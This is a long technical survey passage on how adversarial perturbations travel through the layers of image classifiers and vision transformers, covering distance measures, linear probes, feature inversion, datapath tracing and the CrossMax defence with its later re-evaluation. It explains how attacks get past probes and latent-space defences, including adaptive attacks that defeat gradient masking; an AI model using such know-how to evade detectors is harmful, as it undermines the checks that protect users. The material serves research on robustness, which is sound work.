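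The jumps in the last two steps probably come from where the attacks stop and how the softmax works. Carlini and Wagner's attack gains nothing by going past the border, so it tends to end with two classes almost tied. If the probabilities go from (1, 0) to (0.49, 0.51), they move by 0.72, but the label moves by 1.41, about twice as far, because it depends only on which class is ahead. For FGSM, the softmax can turn a moderate lead in the scores into near certainty. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives a probability of 95%.

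The Carlini-Wagner perturbations were so small that rounding the pixel values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file would have essentially undone them. Steinberg and Munro therefore left those images unrounded, although they rounded the FGSM and BIM images. They also repeated every measurement with cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors). The curves had similar shapes but lower values before the final label. The lower values are expected because cosine distance grows with the square of a small angle, which makes small displacements look even smaller.

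Two attacks can also cause the same misclassification but move the representation to different places. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021) mapped the next-to-last layer of a CIFAR-10 network in two dimensions. Aeroplane images misclassified as ships after an FGSM attack lay at the left edge of the ship cluster, while those attacked with BIM lay at the right edge. The map may exaggerate the separation, but measuring only the distance from the starting point would not show it.

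### The same pattern in other networks

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues compared original and attacked images in five ImageNet networks. They took 50 images from each of eight classes and used BIM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to push each image toward each of the other seven classes. This gave 42,000 attacked images. They also tested adversarial patches, which are visible stickers that change only part of the image.

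The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations fell slowly in the early layers and then quickly in the later ones. It was close to 0.2 for BIM and PGD in the last measured layers of two of the networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack usually caused a smaller fall. The patch began much like BIM and PGD but ended at about the same level as Carlini-Wagner. Mikriukov and colleagues call this pattern a "snowball effect" because the difference between the activations grows faster than linearly with depth.

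The shape of the curve depends partly on the use of cosine similarity as the measure. If a displacement is perpendicular to the original vector and r times as long, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²), which is 0.995 when r is 0.1, 0.89 when r is 0.5 and 0.71 when r is 1. A displacement that grows steadily therefore hardly changes the cosine at first and then seems to accelerate. Mikriukov and colleagues also measured only four layers per network and did not divide by the similarity of unrelated images, which may fall with depth too. Their results clearly show that deep layers change more than shallow ones, but are weaker evidence about how fast the change grows.

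Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, mapped each layer in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours in the full space stay close. Their robustness score for a layer is the share of images whose attacked copy lies nearer to the original on this map than any unaltered image of another class does.

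The experiments used two CIFAR-10 networks, a hand-designed one with 28 convolutional layers and one with ten that was found by evolutionary search. The attacks, versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, brought accuracy close to zero. In both networks, the score was close to 1 in the first layers and close to 0 at the end. In the larger network, it fell mostly in the last of three groups of layers. In the smaller one, under an L2 budget of 0.5, it stayed high until shortly before the last convolution.

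The score fell earlier under an L∞ budget of 8/255. That budget allows perturbations up to 1.74 in Euclidean length, about three and a half times the L2 budget, so the difference may be due more to the size of the perturbation than to its type.

Under the L∞ attack, the smaller network's score dropped sharply at an early convolution, returned to nearly 1 a few layers later and then fell to zero. The recovery could mean that some layers shrink a displacement that earlier ones had enlarged. It could also be an artifact of t-SNE, which maps each layer separately and does not preserve distances. Computing the same score from the full activation vectors would show which explanation is right.

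The overall pattern is more convincing because the check is harder to pass in early layers, where nearly all attacked copies passed, than in late layers, where nearly all failed. Classes usually overlap in early layers, so the nearest image of another class tends to be close. In late layers, the classes are far apart.

However, the exact layer where the fall occurs may differ between networks with the same architecture. When Valentim and colleagues retrained the networks, they could not reproduce the results they had obtained with the published version of the larger one. They suggest that the training procedure matters.

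### Which class the attacked image moves toward

Displacement measures how far an image has moved from its starting point, but not whether it has moved closer to another class. Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, measured distances to classes in two MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network. For each original image, they made an attacked copy and, to control for the size of the input change, a copy with random noise of the same magnitude. They then compared each version's average distance to the correct class, the wrong class that the attack had found, and the other classes.

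As the attacked images passed through the layers, they moved closer to the wrong class and slowly away from the correct one. The original images did not shift this way, but on average they were already closer to that wrong class than to the other wrong classes. Pócoš and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks usually push an image into the nearest wrong class.

These averages can't be compared between layers, so the researchers also counted neighbours. For each attacked image, they found the nearest training images in activation space, looking only at the correct class and the wrong one, and calculated the share from the correct class. This share always lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no normalisation.

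With PGD, almost all neighbours belonged to the wrong class after several layers in the CIFAR-10 network and the fully connected MNIST network. In the convolutional MNIST network, this happened only at the end. An attack that altered as few pixels as possible ended with slightly more neighbours from the wrong class. The Carlini-Wagner attack and a variant that minimises the sum of all pixel changes often left most neighbours in the correct class, even near the last hidden layer, although these attacks succeeded.

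This is possible because the final layer classifies by computing weighted sums, not by counting neighbours, so an image that has just crossed the border gets the wrong label even if most of the training images around it belong to the correct class. Attacks that minimise the perturbation tend to stop just past the border. A successful path therefore doesn't have to reach the middle of the wrong class, and a detector that flags only images deep inside a wrong cluster would miss many of these attacks.

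The size of the perturbation explains only part of the difference between the attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 1.46, seven times the Carlini-Wagner average of 0.21, which probably helps explain why PGD moved the images further. But perturbations from the attack on few pixels were longer still, averaging 2.19, and shifted the neighbours much less than PGD did.

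As a further check, Pócoš and colleagues converted hidden-layer activations back into images. They approximated each attacked image's activations as a weighted mixture of its nearest training activations, then mixed the corresponding training images with the same weights. Distances from this mixture to each class are always measured between images, so they can be compared across layers. The results were similar, with PGD moving furthest toward the wrong class. The change was gradual in the fully connected network and came mostly in the last few hidden layers of the other two.

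Other studies found a stronger shift toward the wrong class. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), the great majority of targeted attacks on ImageNet images brought the representation closer to the target class than the average distance between the original and target classes. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) classified attacked images by their nearest neighbours at successive layers and found that accuracy fell with depth. Pócoš and colleagues' comparison suggests that such results depend heavily on the attack used.

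### Why a small change grows

A simple bound shows how a tiny perturbation can become a large displacement. Let d_l be the displacement at layer l. The offset b_l is the same for both images and cancels, and the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Therefore

‖d_l‖ ≤ ‖W_l‖ · ‖d_(l−1)‖,

where ‖W_l‖, the layer's gain, is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any vector. Applying this layer after layer gives

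‖d_L‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖ · ‖δ‖.

The final displacement can't exceed the size of the perturbation times the product of all the layers' gains. The normalised distance grows only when a layer stretches the displacement more than it stretches typical differences between images, so a layer that doubles everything has a gain of 2 but leaves the normalised distance unchanged. If a relative change of 0.01 grows by a factor of 1.5 at each layer, it reaches about 0.58 after ten layers, because 1.5¹⁰ is about 58.

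The bound is usually far too high, because growth can reach it only if the displacement at every layer points in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two activations and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a gain of 2, so the bound allows fourfold growth, but together they leave every vector unchanged. The ReLU also removes displacement wherever a unit stays at zero for both images. A high product of gains therefore doesn't show that an attack exists, although a low enough product can rule one out within a given budget.

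The same reasoning explains why attacks grow more than noise. Suppose each of ten 512-unit layers stretches the same direction by a factor of 1.5 and leaves the other 511 directions unchanged. An attack of size 0.01 along the stretched direction grows to about 0.58. Random noise of the same size has about 4% of its length along that direction, so it typically grows to about 0.027.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured this growth in an ImageNet network, using 30 attacked images and copies with Gaussian noise. At each layer, they divided the change in activations by the size of the original activations. At the top layer, this relative change was much larger for the attacked images than for the noisy ones, which they call the "error amplification effect".

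They also tried to remove the perturbation with a denoiser, a second network trained to restore the original pixels. It removed much of the perturbation from the image, but what remained grew from layer to layer and ended nearly as large as under the full attack. Though small in the image, the remaining perturbation evidently still pointed in a damaging direction.

### Whether a larger displacement makes a stronger attack

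The direction of a displacement matters as well as its size. In the last hidden layer, a displacement d changes the lead of the correct class y over a rival class j by (w_y − w_j) · d, where w_y and w_j are the final-layer weight vectors for the two classes. Only the part of d along w_y − w_j affects that lead.

Steinberg and Munro's results fit this, since the Carlini-Wagner attack had the highest success rate and the smallest displacement in the hidden layers. But that attack is designed to find small perturbations, so the comparison shows only that an attack can succeed without a large displacement. The size of the displacement could still matter when the attack and budget stay the same.

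Liao and colleagues' denoisers provide a better test because they all received the same attacked images. The table gives the results for attacks with a budget of 16/255. The remaining change is the average difference from the original image per pixel value, on the scale Liao and colleagues used.

| Treatment of the attacked image | Remaining change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
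| Simple denoiser trained on pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| Stronger denoiser trained on pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The stronger denoiser removed more than 60% of the change at the input without improving accuracy. Accuracy was far higher with the simple denoiser, even though it left more than twice as much of the change in place, so a smaller change at the input did not mean a weaker attack.

Accuracy was more closely related to the size of the displacement near the output than to the size of the change in the pixels. Liao and colleagues trained another denoiser to restore the network's class scores instead of the pixels. The denoised images differed from the originals even more than the attacked images did, but the displacement at the final layer fell almost to the level of random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. The attacks in these tests did not take the denoisers into account, so the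 results don't measure how well the defence would resist an attacker who knew about it.

Displacement also tends to be smaller in networks that resist attacks. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compared layers using CKA, a measure of how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Clean and attacked inputs had very similar representations in adversarially trained networks but different ones in ordinary networks. Because this comparison is between networks, it can't show which attacks on a single network will succeed.

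A larger displacement can help an attacker. Huang, Belongie and Lim (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack*, started with an existing adversarial image and changed it further to increase the displacement at a chosen hidden layer. The new images fooled other models more often. Because the starting image was already adversarial, this doesn't show that a large displacement in an arbitrary direction would work as well.

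Mikriukov and colleagues tested the effect of direction more directly by breaking the displacements at a deep layer into a few common directions, then adding the part along one direction at a time to the original activations. One or two of three directions usually raised the target class's probability and lowered the original's, though more slowly than the full displacement did. The remaining direction often strengthened the original class. So part of an attack's movement can work against the attack, even though it adds to the total length.

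Attacks aimed at "taxi" had similar directions whether the original image showed a vehicle, an animal or a fruit. This suggests that many paths to one target share a direction in the deep layers. Mikriukov and colleagues counted a direction as reproducing the attack if it shifted the probabilities the right way, which is a looser standard than requiring the label to change. Their method for finding directions also discarded all negative components of the displacement, so it could miss an attack that works mainly by switching units off.

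The most recent test, *PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), studied world action models, which control robots by using an internal representation of what the camera sees to choose movements. The part that chooses movements reads the visual part through "keys", which determine where it looks, and "values", which determine what information it receives. *PASA-KV* attacked each of 30 layers in turn and compared the displacement there with attack strength, the share of tasks the robot then failed.

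Across the 30 layers, attack strength had a correlation of 0.316 with how far the keys moved and 0.528 with how far the values moved. With so few layers, the first correlation could easily arise by chance, while the second probably reflects a real but moderate relationship. Attacking one layer moved the keys further than attacking any other, yet the robot still completed 94.5% of its tasks. Attacking another layer moved both the keys and the values less, but the robot completed only 3.5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how the rest of the model processes the changed representation.

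Their test compares layers in one robot controller, so we can't use it to judge whether displacement separates successful from failed attacks on an image classifier at a given layer. The 1,557 failed FGSM attacks that Steinberg and Munro left out would allow that comparison, because they used the same network, method and budget as the 7,710 successes. At checkpoint 7, one could compare the total length of the displacement in the two groups, then only its component along w_y − w_j. If the lengths overlap but the component separates the groups once we account for the original lead, most failures were due to the direction of the displacement. If the failed attacks moved the activations less, size would matter more than most of the evidence so far suggests.

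## What class each layer still reports under attack

Researchers can train a linear probe on clean images and apply it to attacked ones to see which class a layer's activations resemble during an attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, put a probe on every layer of an image classifier. After an attack on the output, almost all of the probes still predicted the right class, and only those on the last layers predicted a different one. This result and the steady drift that distance studies find can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also based a defence on their finding, but a later evaluation showed that it was much weaker than they had claimed.

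### A probe on every layer

The classifier was a ResNet152, a 152-layer residual network pretrained on ImageNet. Fort and Lakshminarayanan recorded its activations at 54 points, numbered as layers 0 to 53. They trained one probe per point on CIFAR-10, keeping the network's own weights fixed.

When an attack makes a network label a car as a tortoise, the middle layers might respond as they would to a shell and legs, or they might still respond to the car's wheels and doors.

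Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran 128 attacks on the final output with a budget of 8/255. On clean images, the accuracy of the probes rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, it was only slightly lower than on clean ones at every layer except the last, where it fell sharply. The average probability that the probes gave to the attacker's target class rose only in the last layers. They conclude that the hidden activations of an attacked image keep the character of the original class.

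A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, makes the same claim, but it used the same kind of network and dataset, so it adds little independent support. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) is a better check, because a separate group trained 52 probes on CIFAR-10 and also found that early probes kept their accuracy under attacks on the output while later ones lost it. But the group used Fort and Lakshminarayanan's code, so the check doesn't show whether other kinds of network behave the same way.

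The results for the earliest layers are the least surprising, because probes there are less accurate even on clean images and probably rely on simple properties such as colour, which a change of 8/255 per pixel value can barely alter. The results for the layers shortly before the final ones are more informative. Probes there classify clean images well, so an attack could have reduced their accuracy much more.

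A correct probe also doesn't mean that the attack has left the layer alone. If no connection skips past layer l, the output depends on the image only through that layer's activations:

output = F_l(h_l),

where F_l stands for all the computation after layer l. When the output is wrong, h_l must already contain whatever makes it wrong. The same activations therefore lead to the right class under the probe's linear rule and to the wrong class under the rest of the network. What the experiment shows is that a linear rule fitted to clean images can still recover the original class.

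### Attacks aimed at hidden layers

In their second experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probes instead of the output. They aimed 512 attacks with the same budget at the probe on layer 0, 10, 27, 43 or 53, then measured the accuracy of all the other probes.

Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero each time, but attacks on early layers mainly fooled early probes, and the same pattern held for middle and late layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this "adversarial layer de-correlation".

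In an attack on layer 10, the path across layers crosses the layer-10 probe's class border but returns to the correct class's side in later layers. This isn't a failed attack in the usual sense, because it wasn't aimed at the output. But it shows that activations can cross a class border in one layer without changing the final label.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two activations, and a positive value of either one indicates the right class. The probe uses only the first, and the later layers use only the second. The original image produces the activations (2, 2).

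| Attack | Activations | Probe | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | Right | Right |
| On the probe | (−1, 2) | Wrong | Right |
| On the output | (2, −1) | Right | Wrong |

The last two rows reproduce both of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's findings, even though the layer is equally hard to attack in either direction. In a real network, the probe and the later layers would use some of the same directions, so an attack on one would partly affect the other.

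How much the layers share may depend on how the network was trained. Fort and Lakshminarayanan say they fine-tuned their network on CIFAR-10, but they describe their layer-to-layer tests as training only linear read-outs on CIFAR-10, on top of a frozen ImageNet network. If the network was frozen, its training would not have specifically encouraged the later layers to use the directions that best separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes at layer 10 or 27.

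This might explain why *LAFEAT* (2021) found a much less local effect. It attacked the 17th convolutional layer of an ordinarily trained network, using CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes. The attack scrambled activations throughout the network and made the output wrong. *LAFEAT* compared the activations of the most active channels rather than using class probes, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, its result suggests that the effects of an attack on a middle layer can spread beyond that layer.

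### Rebuilding the image from its activations

Evidence that attacked images keep information about the original class is older than these probes. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, used feature inversion, which starts from a layer's activations and searches for an image that would produce them. For the activations of an attacked image x′, the search minimises

‖h_l(z) − h_l(x′)‖² + R(z)

over images z, where R penalises images that look unnatural. They did this for two ImageNet networks. The images they recovered from deep activations after a PGD attack looked remarkably like those they recovered from the clean photograph.

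On its own, this is weaker evidence than it seems. The attacked image exactly matches the activations used as the search target, and it looks just like the original to a person. An inversion that resembles the original could therefore reflect the small size of the perturbation rather than what the network has kept.

Ganeshan and colleagues designed their own attack, the Feature Disruptive Attack, to disturb every layer at once by weakening activations above the layer's average and strengthening those below it. Its perturbations are also small, but inverting the resulting activations no longer gave a recognisable version of the original image. So the inversion depends on what happens inside the network. However, the pictures are only a few examples, and viewers have to judge their similarity by eye.

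Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, and gave the attacked images to a caption generator built on the same classifier. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. In a separate test with the same budget, they measured the cosine distance between original and attacked images in the last hidden layer.

| Image | Cosine distance | Caption score |
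|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 103.2 |
| PGD, away from the predicted class | 0.51 | 48.0 |
| PGD, toward the least likely class | 0.49 | 47.1 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 0.55 | 4.9 |
| White noise in place of a photograph | Not measured | 2.8 |

The captions kept nearly half their score after PGD, but after the Feature Disruptive Attack they scored little better than captions of pure noise. The three attacks nevertheless moved the last hidden layer's activations by nearly the same cosine distance. That distance is evidently a poor measure of how much usable information remains.

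The caption generator's copy of Inception-V3 had gone through two million further training steps, so PGD may have done less damage partly because it was attacking a slightly different network. But much of the difference remained when the attacks used the caption generator's own network. PGD then lowered the score from 94.9 to 31.7, and the Feature Disruptive Attack lowered it to 4.1.

Even the output can retain traces of the original class. On a 152-layer ImageNet network, Ganeshan and colleagues ran PGD with a Carlini-Wagner-style objective, which stops increasing once the wrong class is ahead. Among the images that fooled the network, the original class fell on average to about 22nd place out of 1,000, and the winning class had been in about fifth place before the attack. PGD with the usual loss pushed the original class down to about 247th place. How much of the original class remains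 therefore depends on the attack's objective as well as on the network.

### Gradual movement and a late change of class

Steady drift and a late change of class are compatible because a label records only which class is ahead, and not by how much.

Suppose a two-class network has five layers with a probe on each, and the original image has a margin of 5 at every probe. An attack lowers these margins to 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1. With two classes, a margin m gives the wrong class a probability of 1/(1 + eᵐ).

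| Layer | Margin under attack | Margin lost | Probe's label | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Right | 2% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Right | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Right | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Right | 27% |
| 5 | −1 | 6 | Wrong | 73% |

The attack does more damage at each successive layer, but the label changes only once. Anyone looking only at the labels would conclude that the first four layers had resisted the attack completely. The probability of the wrong class also makes the change look later than it is, because the softmax compresses large margins. Losing the first point of margin raises that probability by about one percentage point, while the drop from 1 to −1 raises it by 46.

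If the attack had lowered the final margin only to 1, it would have failed, and all five probes would have given the right label, as they do for an unaltered image. Margins could distinguish a failed attack from no attack where probe labels can't, and could also show whether a failed attack falls behind a successful one early or only in the last layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies and average probabilities, and their attacks brought accuracy to zero at the targeted layer, so there were no failures to compare.

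A steady loss of margin probably doesn't fully explain Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results. If the margin fell in equal steps from 5 to −1 over 54 layers, it would reach 1 at layer 36, where the target class would already have a probability of 27%. But they saw the target's probability rise only in the very last layers. One possible reason is that clean margins grow with depth, since later probes are more accurate, and this growth hides some of the damage.

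Another explanation is that the attack first moves the activations in directions that the probes ignore. For example, if a layer's probe uses only the first activation, an attack that changes (2, 0) to (2, −3) moves the activations a distance of 3 but leaves the probe's score at 2. If the next layer adds the two activations, the score there falls from 2 to −1, so the class changes one layer after the distance becomes large. If this explanation is right, the margins in the table would stay close to 5 until the last layers and then drop suddenly. Plotting the probes' average margin at each layer would show which explanation accounts for more of the effect.

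The layer at which the class seems to change also depends on how we read the class at each layer. When Pócoš and colleagues counted nearest neighbours in their CIFAR-10 network, the wrong class outnumbered the correct one after several layers. This doesn't contradict the late change in the ResNet152, because the networks were different.

### Vision transformers

The experiments so far used convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information at every layer. In the usual design, an extra class token collects the information used to classify the image.

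In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) followed the class token through a 12-layer vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They took five images from each of 100 classes and paired each with a randomly chosen target image. Their attack changed the original image until its final representation matched the target's. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity of the attacked image to the original and to the target.

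| Layers | Similarity to the original | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | High | No marked rise |
| 3 to 8 | Falls gradually | No marked rise |
| 9 to 11 | Falls sharply | Rises |

The example with five margins shows this combination. The attacked image drifts away from the original for several layers before it starts to resemble the target. Islam and colleagues infer that the early layers already contain the changes behind the error in a hidden form, which is consistent with the argument that each layer's activations determine the output.

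The attack partly guarantees the rise at the end, because it makes the final representation match the target. It doesn't guarantee that the rise begins only at layer 9, so that part is informative. However, the result measures cosine similarity rather than class labels, and an attack on the final representation might produce a different pattern across the layers than an attack on the class scores.

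In the forum post *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing*, Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues used probes on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that links pictures to text. The probes detected simple concepts such as "sphere" and "yellow" in photographs of fruit and vegetables. As an iterative attack changed the label from "lemon" to "tomato", the "sphere" probe on layer 11 gradually began to respond, but those on layers 0 and 6 did not. When the attack changed "lemon" to "banana", the output of the "yellow" probes stayed the same at all three layers. Both fruits are yellow, so the attack didn't need to change that concept.

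Poupart and colleagues call these results preliminary and aren't fully confident that their probes detect the intended concepts. On clean images, the "sphere" probe also works better in later layers, so it might miss a change in the early ones. The post is most useful for showing both kinds of path in the same attack, since the concept shifts step by step at layer 11 as the attack proceeds but stays where it was at layer 6.

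An attack can succeed even when the changes it makes to hidden activations don't resemble the target. *Line of Sight* (2025) attacked a model that answers questions about images and described the changes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once. The attack usually altered hundreds of features, and the ones it altered most had no clear connection to the answer the attacker wanted. This may reflect the choice of features as much as the attack, because the autoencoder finds only the features its training favours.

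Another way to read a class from each layer of a transformer is to apply the network's own final classifier to the class token at every layer, as Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. This works because the token has the same number of activations throughout. It also avoids the problem that a separately trained probe may use directions the network ignores. But the classifier was trained only on the last layer, so a wrong answer at an early layer may only mean that the layer represents the class differently.

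Gao and colleagues used blurred and noisy images, not attacks, despite the word "adversarial" in the title. After further training on the most strongly blurred images, their network reached the right class at an earlier layer on average. Repeating the layer-by-layer measurement on successful and failed attacks would show whether the class changes as late under the network's own read-out as under trained probes.

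### From untouched layers to a defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the hidden layers as having some built-in robustness to attacks on the full classifier. This is literally true of what they measured, since the perturbation that fools the output doesn't fool the probe on layer 27. But layer 27 isn't robust in the usual sense, which requires that no perturbation within the budget can fool it. Their second experiment found perturbations that do.

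A defence can combine the class predictions of many layers, so that an attacker has to find one perturbation that makes enough of them wrong at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan expected this to be difficult because an attack on one group of layers tends to have little effect on the others.

Averaging the layers' scores could let a single very confident layer outweigh the rest. A rule called CrossMax was designed to prevent this. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from that class's scores. Finally, it takes the median for each class or, when combining layers of one network, the third-highest value.

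Suppose three classifiers give the classes cat and dog the scores (3, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 9). The averages are 1.7 for cat and 3 for dog, so dog wins because of the one fooled classifier. After the first subtraction, the scores are (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−9, 0). The highest value for each class is now 0, so the second subtraction changes nothing. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so cat wins.

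The full defence also gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Version of the defence | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41% | 25% |
| Resolutions and combined layers | 53% | 46% |
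| Three such networks together | 72% | 48% |

The claimed 72% and 48% come from combining three networks, so they don't measure what the hidden layers contribute. Adding the hidden layers to the multi-resolution version raised robust accuracy by 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. Many of these tests used only 128 images, so a figure near 50% is uncertain by about four points in either direction.

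Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, and here the limit was very loose. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the version that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had released publicly. AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, close to the published results for that version. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the original claims were too strong, and that the defence's randomness and its way of combining layers had masked the gradients. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that existed, like the failures that Pintor and colleagues describe.

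These numbers are from the corrected version of February 2025. The first version, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), wrongly reported 4% and 1%. Fort (2025) explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's image instead of from the original, so the total change to a pixel value could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake.

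Fort also tested a stronger version that used all 54 layers, against attacks that stayed within the budget, and reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the 14% that Zhang and colleagues found for the released version, and is still less than half of the original 48%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the three-network combination behind the 72%, because its trained networks and training code weren't public, so its true robustness is unknown. But it combines layers in the same way, so there is no good reason to accept the 72% as reported.

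Fort raises a different objection, that some successful attacks may not be errors. One made the defended network label a house as a road, and another made it label the sea as a mountain. When he showed both images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the network. If a perturbation within 8/255 changes what people see, it is hard to call the new label wrong. But two images and a limited choice of answers aren't enough to establish how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues report that only some of their perturbations resembled the new class.

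In their re-evaluation, Zhang and colleagues attacked the complete defence. They did not dispute the probe experiments' finding that an ordinary attack on the output leaves most of the probes correct. Such an attack isn't optimised to fool the probes, because its loss contains only the final scores, so a layer whose probe stays correct may still be easy to attack. The Feature Disruptive Attack disturbs all the layers of a network at once, and *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* found that a perturbation within the same budget of 8/255 can fool the probes across the layers together.

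## Which units and feature maps carry the change

Distances and probes describe a layer as a whole, so they can't show which of its units an attack acts on. Several research groups have tried to identify those units. In the two most detailed cases, an expert traced a classifier's error on an image of a panda to units that no longer detected the panda's ear, and its error on one of a cannon to units that no longer detected the wheel. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them by restoring the units, and the pattern behind them appeared in only a small share of attacked images.

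### Extracting a datapath

In a convolutional network, each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) tried to find the units that a prediction depends on. They call these units and their connections a datapath. Graph-based attack detectors such as NeuroTrace and attribution graphs of jailbreaks use a similar idea.

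Picking the most active units can mislead. For a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, the most active feature map in ResNet-101, a 101-layer ImageNet network, responded to a ball. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of units S that preserves the prediction, by minimising

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|².

Here p(x) is the network's prediction for image x, p(x; S) is the prediction using only the units in S, and λ sets how strongly the method favours small sets.

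A large network has far too many subsets to try. Liu and colleagues select whole feature maps instead of single units, treat each layer separately, and give each map a weight z_j between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). They then estimate the effect of all the weights from a single gradient calculation:

p(x) − p(x; z) ≈ Σ_j (1 − z_j) · a_j · ∂p/∂a_j,

where a_j holds the activations of map j. If a_j · ∂p/∂a_j is 0.3 for some map, removing it should lower the prediction by about 0.3. For the sheepdog, this method ignored the ball and selected maps for the ears, the head and the white strip between the eyes.

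The smallest set of feature maps is not always unique, because several maps may detect nearly the same thing. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up with the same title, extracted two almost equally good datapaths for one image of a deer, each with a different map for the deer's head. If the method selects one map for the original image and the other for the attacked one, the paths seem to diverge even though they haven't.

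Their constrained version extracts one path first and penalises later ones for differing from it. For image i, it minimises

(p(x_i) − p(x_i; z_i))² + λ|z_i| + γ Σ_(j<i) ‖z_j − z_i‖.

The last term makes the choice between equivalent maps more consistent, but it can also hide a real difference if γ is too large. Where two paths diverge therefore depends partly on γ.

Cao and colleagues compare the attacked image's path with the paths of the original image and a clean image from the wrong class. They say the paths "diverge" where the attacked image's path leaves that of the original and "merge" where it joins that of the wrong-class image.

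### The panda and the cannon

The experts used the method to analyse their own attack. They came from the team that won two adversarial attack competitions in 2017. The attack reduced ResNet-101's accuracy on 1,000 competition images from 96.3% to 0.9%. One expert chose an image of a panda that the network labelled as a guenon monkey after the attack.

The 2018 study compared 11 panda images with attacked versions that the network labelled as guenons. The similarity between the activations along the original and attacked images' datapaths was almost 1 in the early layers, then dropped sharply at one layer and continued falling toward 0. At the layer where it first dropped, the most affected feature map normally detected black patches resembling a panda's ear. In the next layer, a feature map for panda faces also failed to respond.

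In 2020, the same expert traced the error further back. The letters in the table label layers in order of depth.

| Layer | What the map normally detects | What happened under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A, where the paths start to part | Boundaries between black and white | Missed the outline of the ear |
| B | Animals' eyes | Responded to a spot in the top right corner |
| C, where the gap becomes large | Black circles, such as a panda's ear | Missed the ear |
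| C | Monkey faces | Responded to the top right corner |
| E, where the path joins the monkey's | Monkeys | Responded to the same area |

He concluded that the attack hid the outline of the ear, which made "panda" less likely, and created something like an eye in the same region. A dark strip near that eye, with lighter patches on both sides, resembled a monkey's nose and cheeks. The strip was already in the original photograph, but the monkey-face map responded to it only after the attack.

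The attack on the cannon image, which the network labelled a racket with a probability of 0.997, followed a similar course. A feature map for cannon wheels stopped responding, and the expert traced this to an earlier map that no longer detected the wheel's shafts. He suspected that the perturbation had blurred their edges. Where the path merged with the racket's, the attack had strengthened the response to two existing parts of the picture, streaks on the ground that resembled a racket's net and a gun mount that resembled its throat.

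The "root cause" of the panda error changed between the two studies, from the ear detector to the boundary detector before it. Tracing back further might reveal an earlier cause, since the perturbation enters at the image and passes through every layer. The expert also knew the wrong label before he looked for monkey-like features, and a layer with hundreds of maps gave him many chances to find one that fit.

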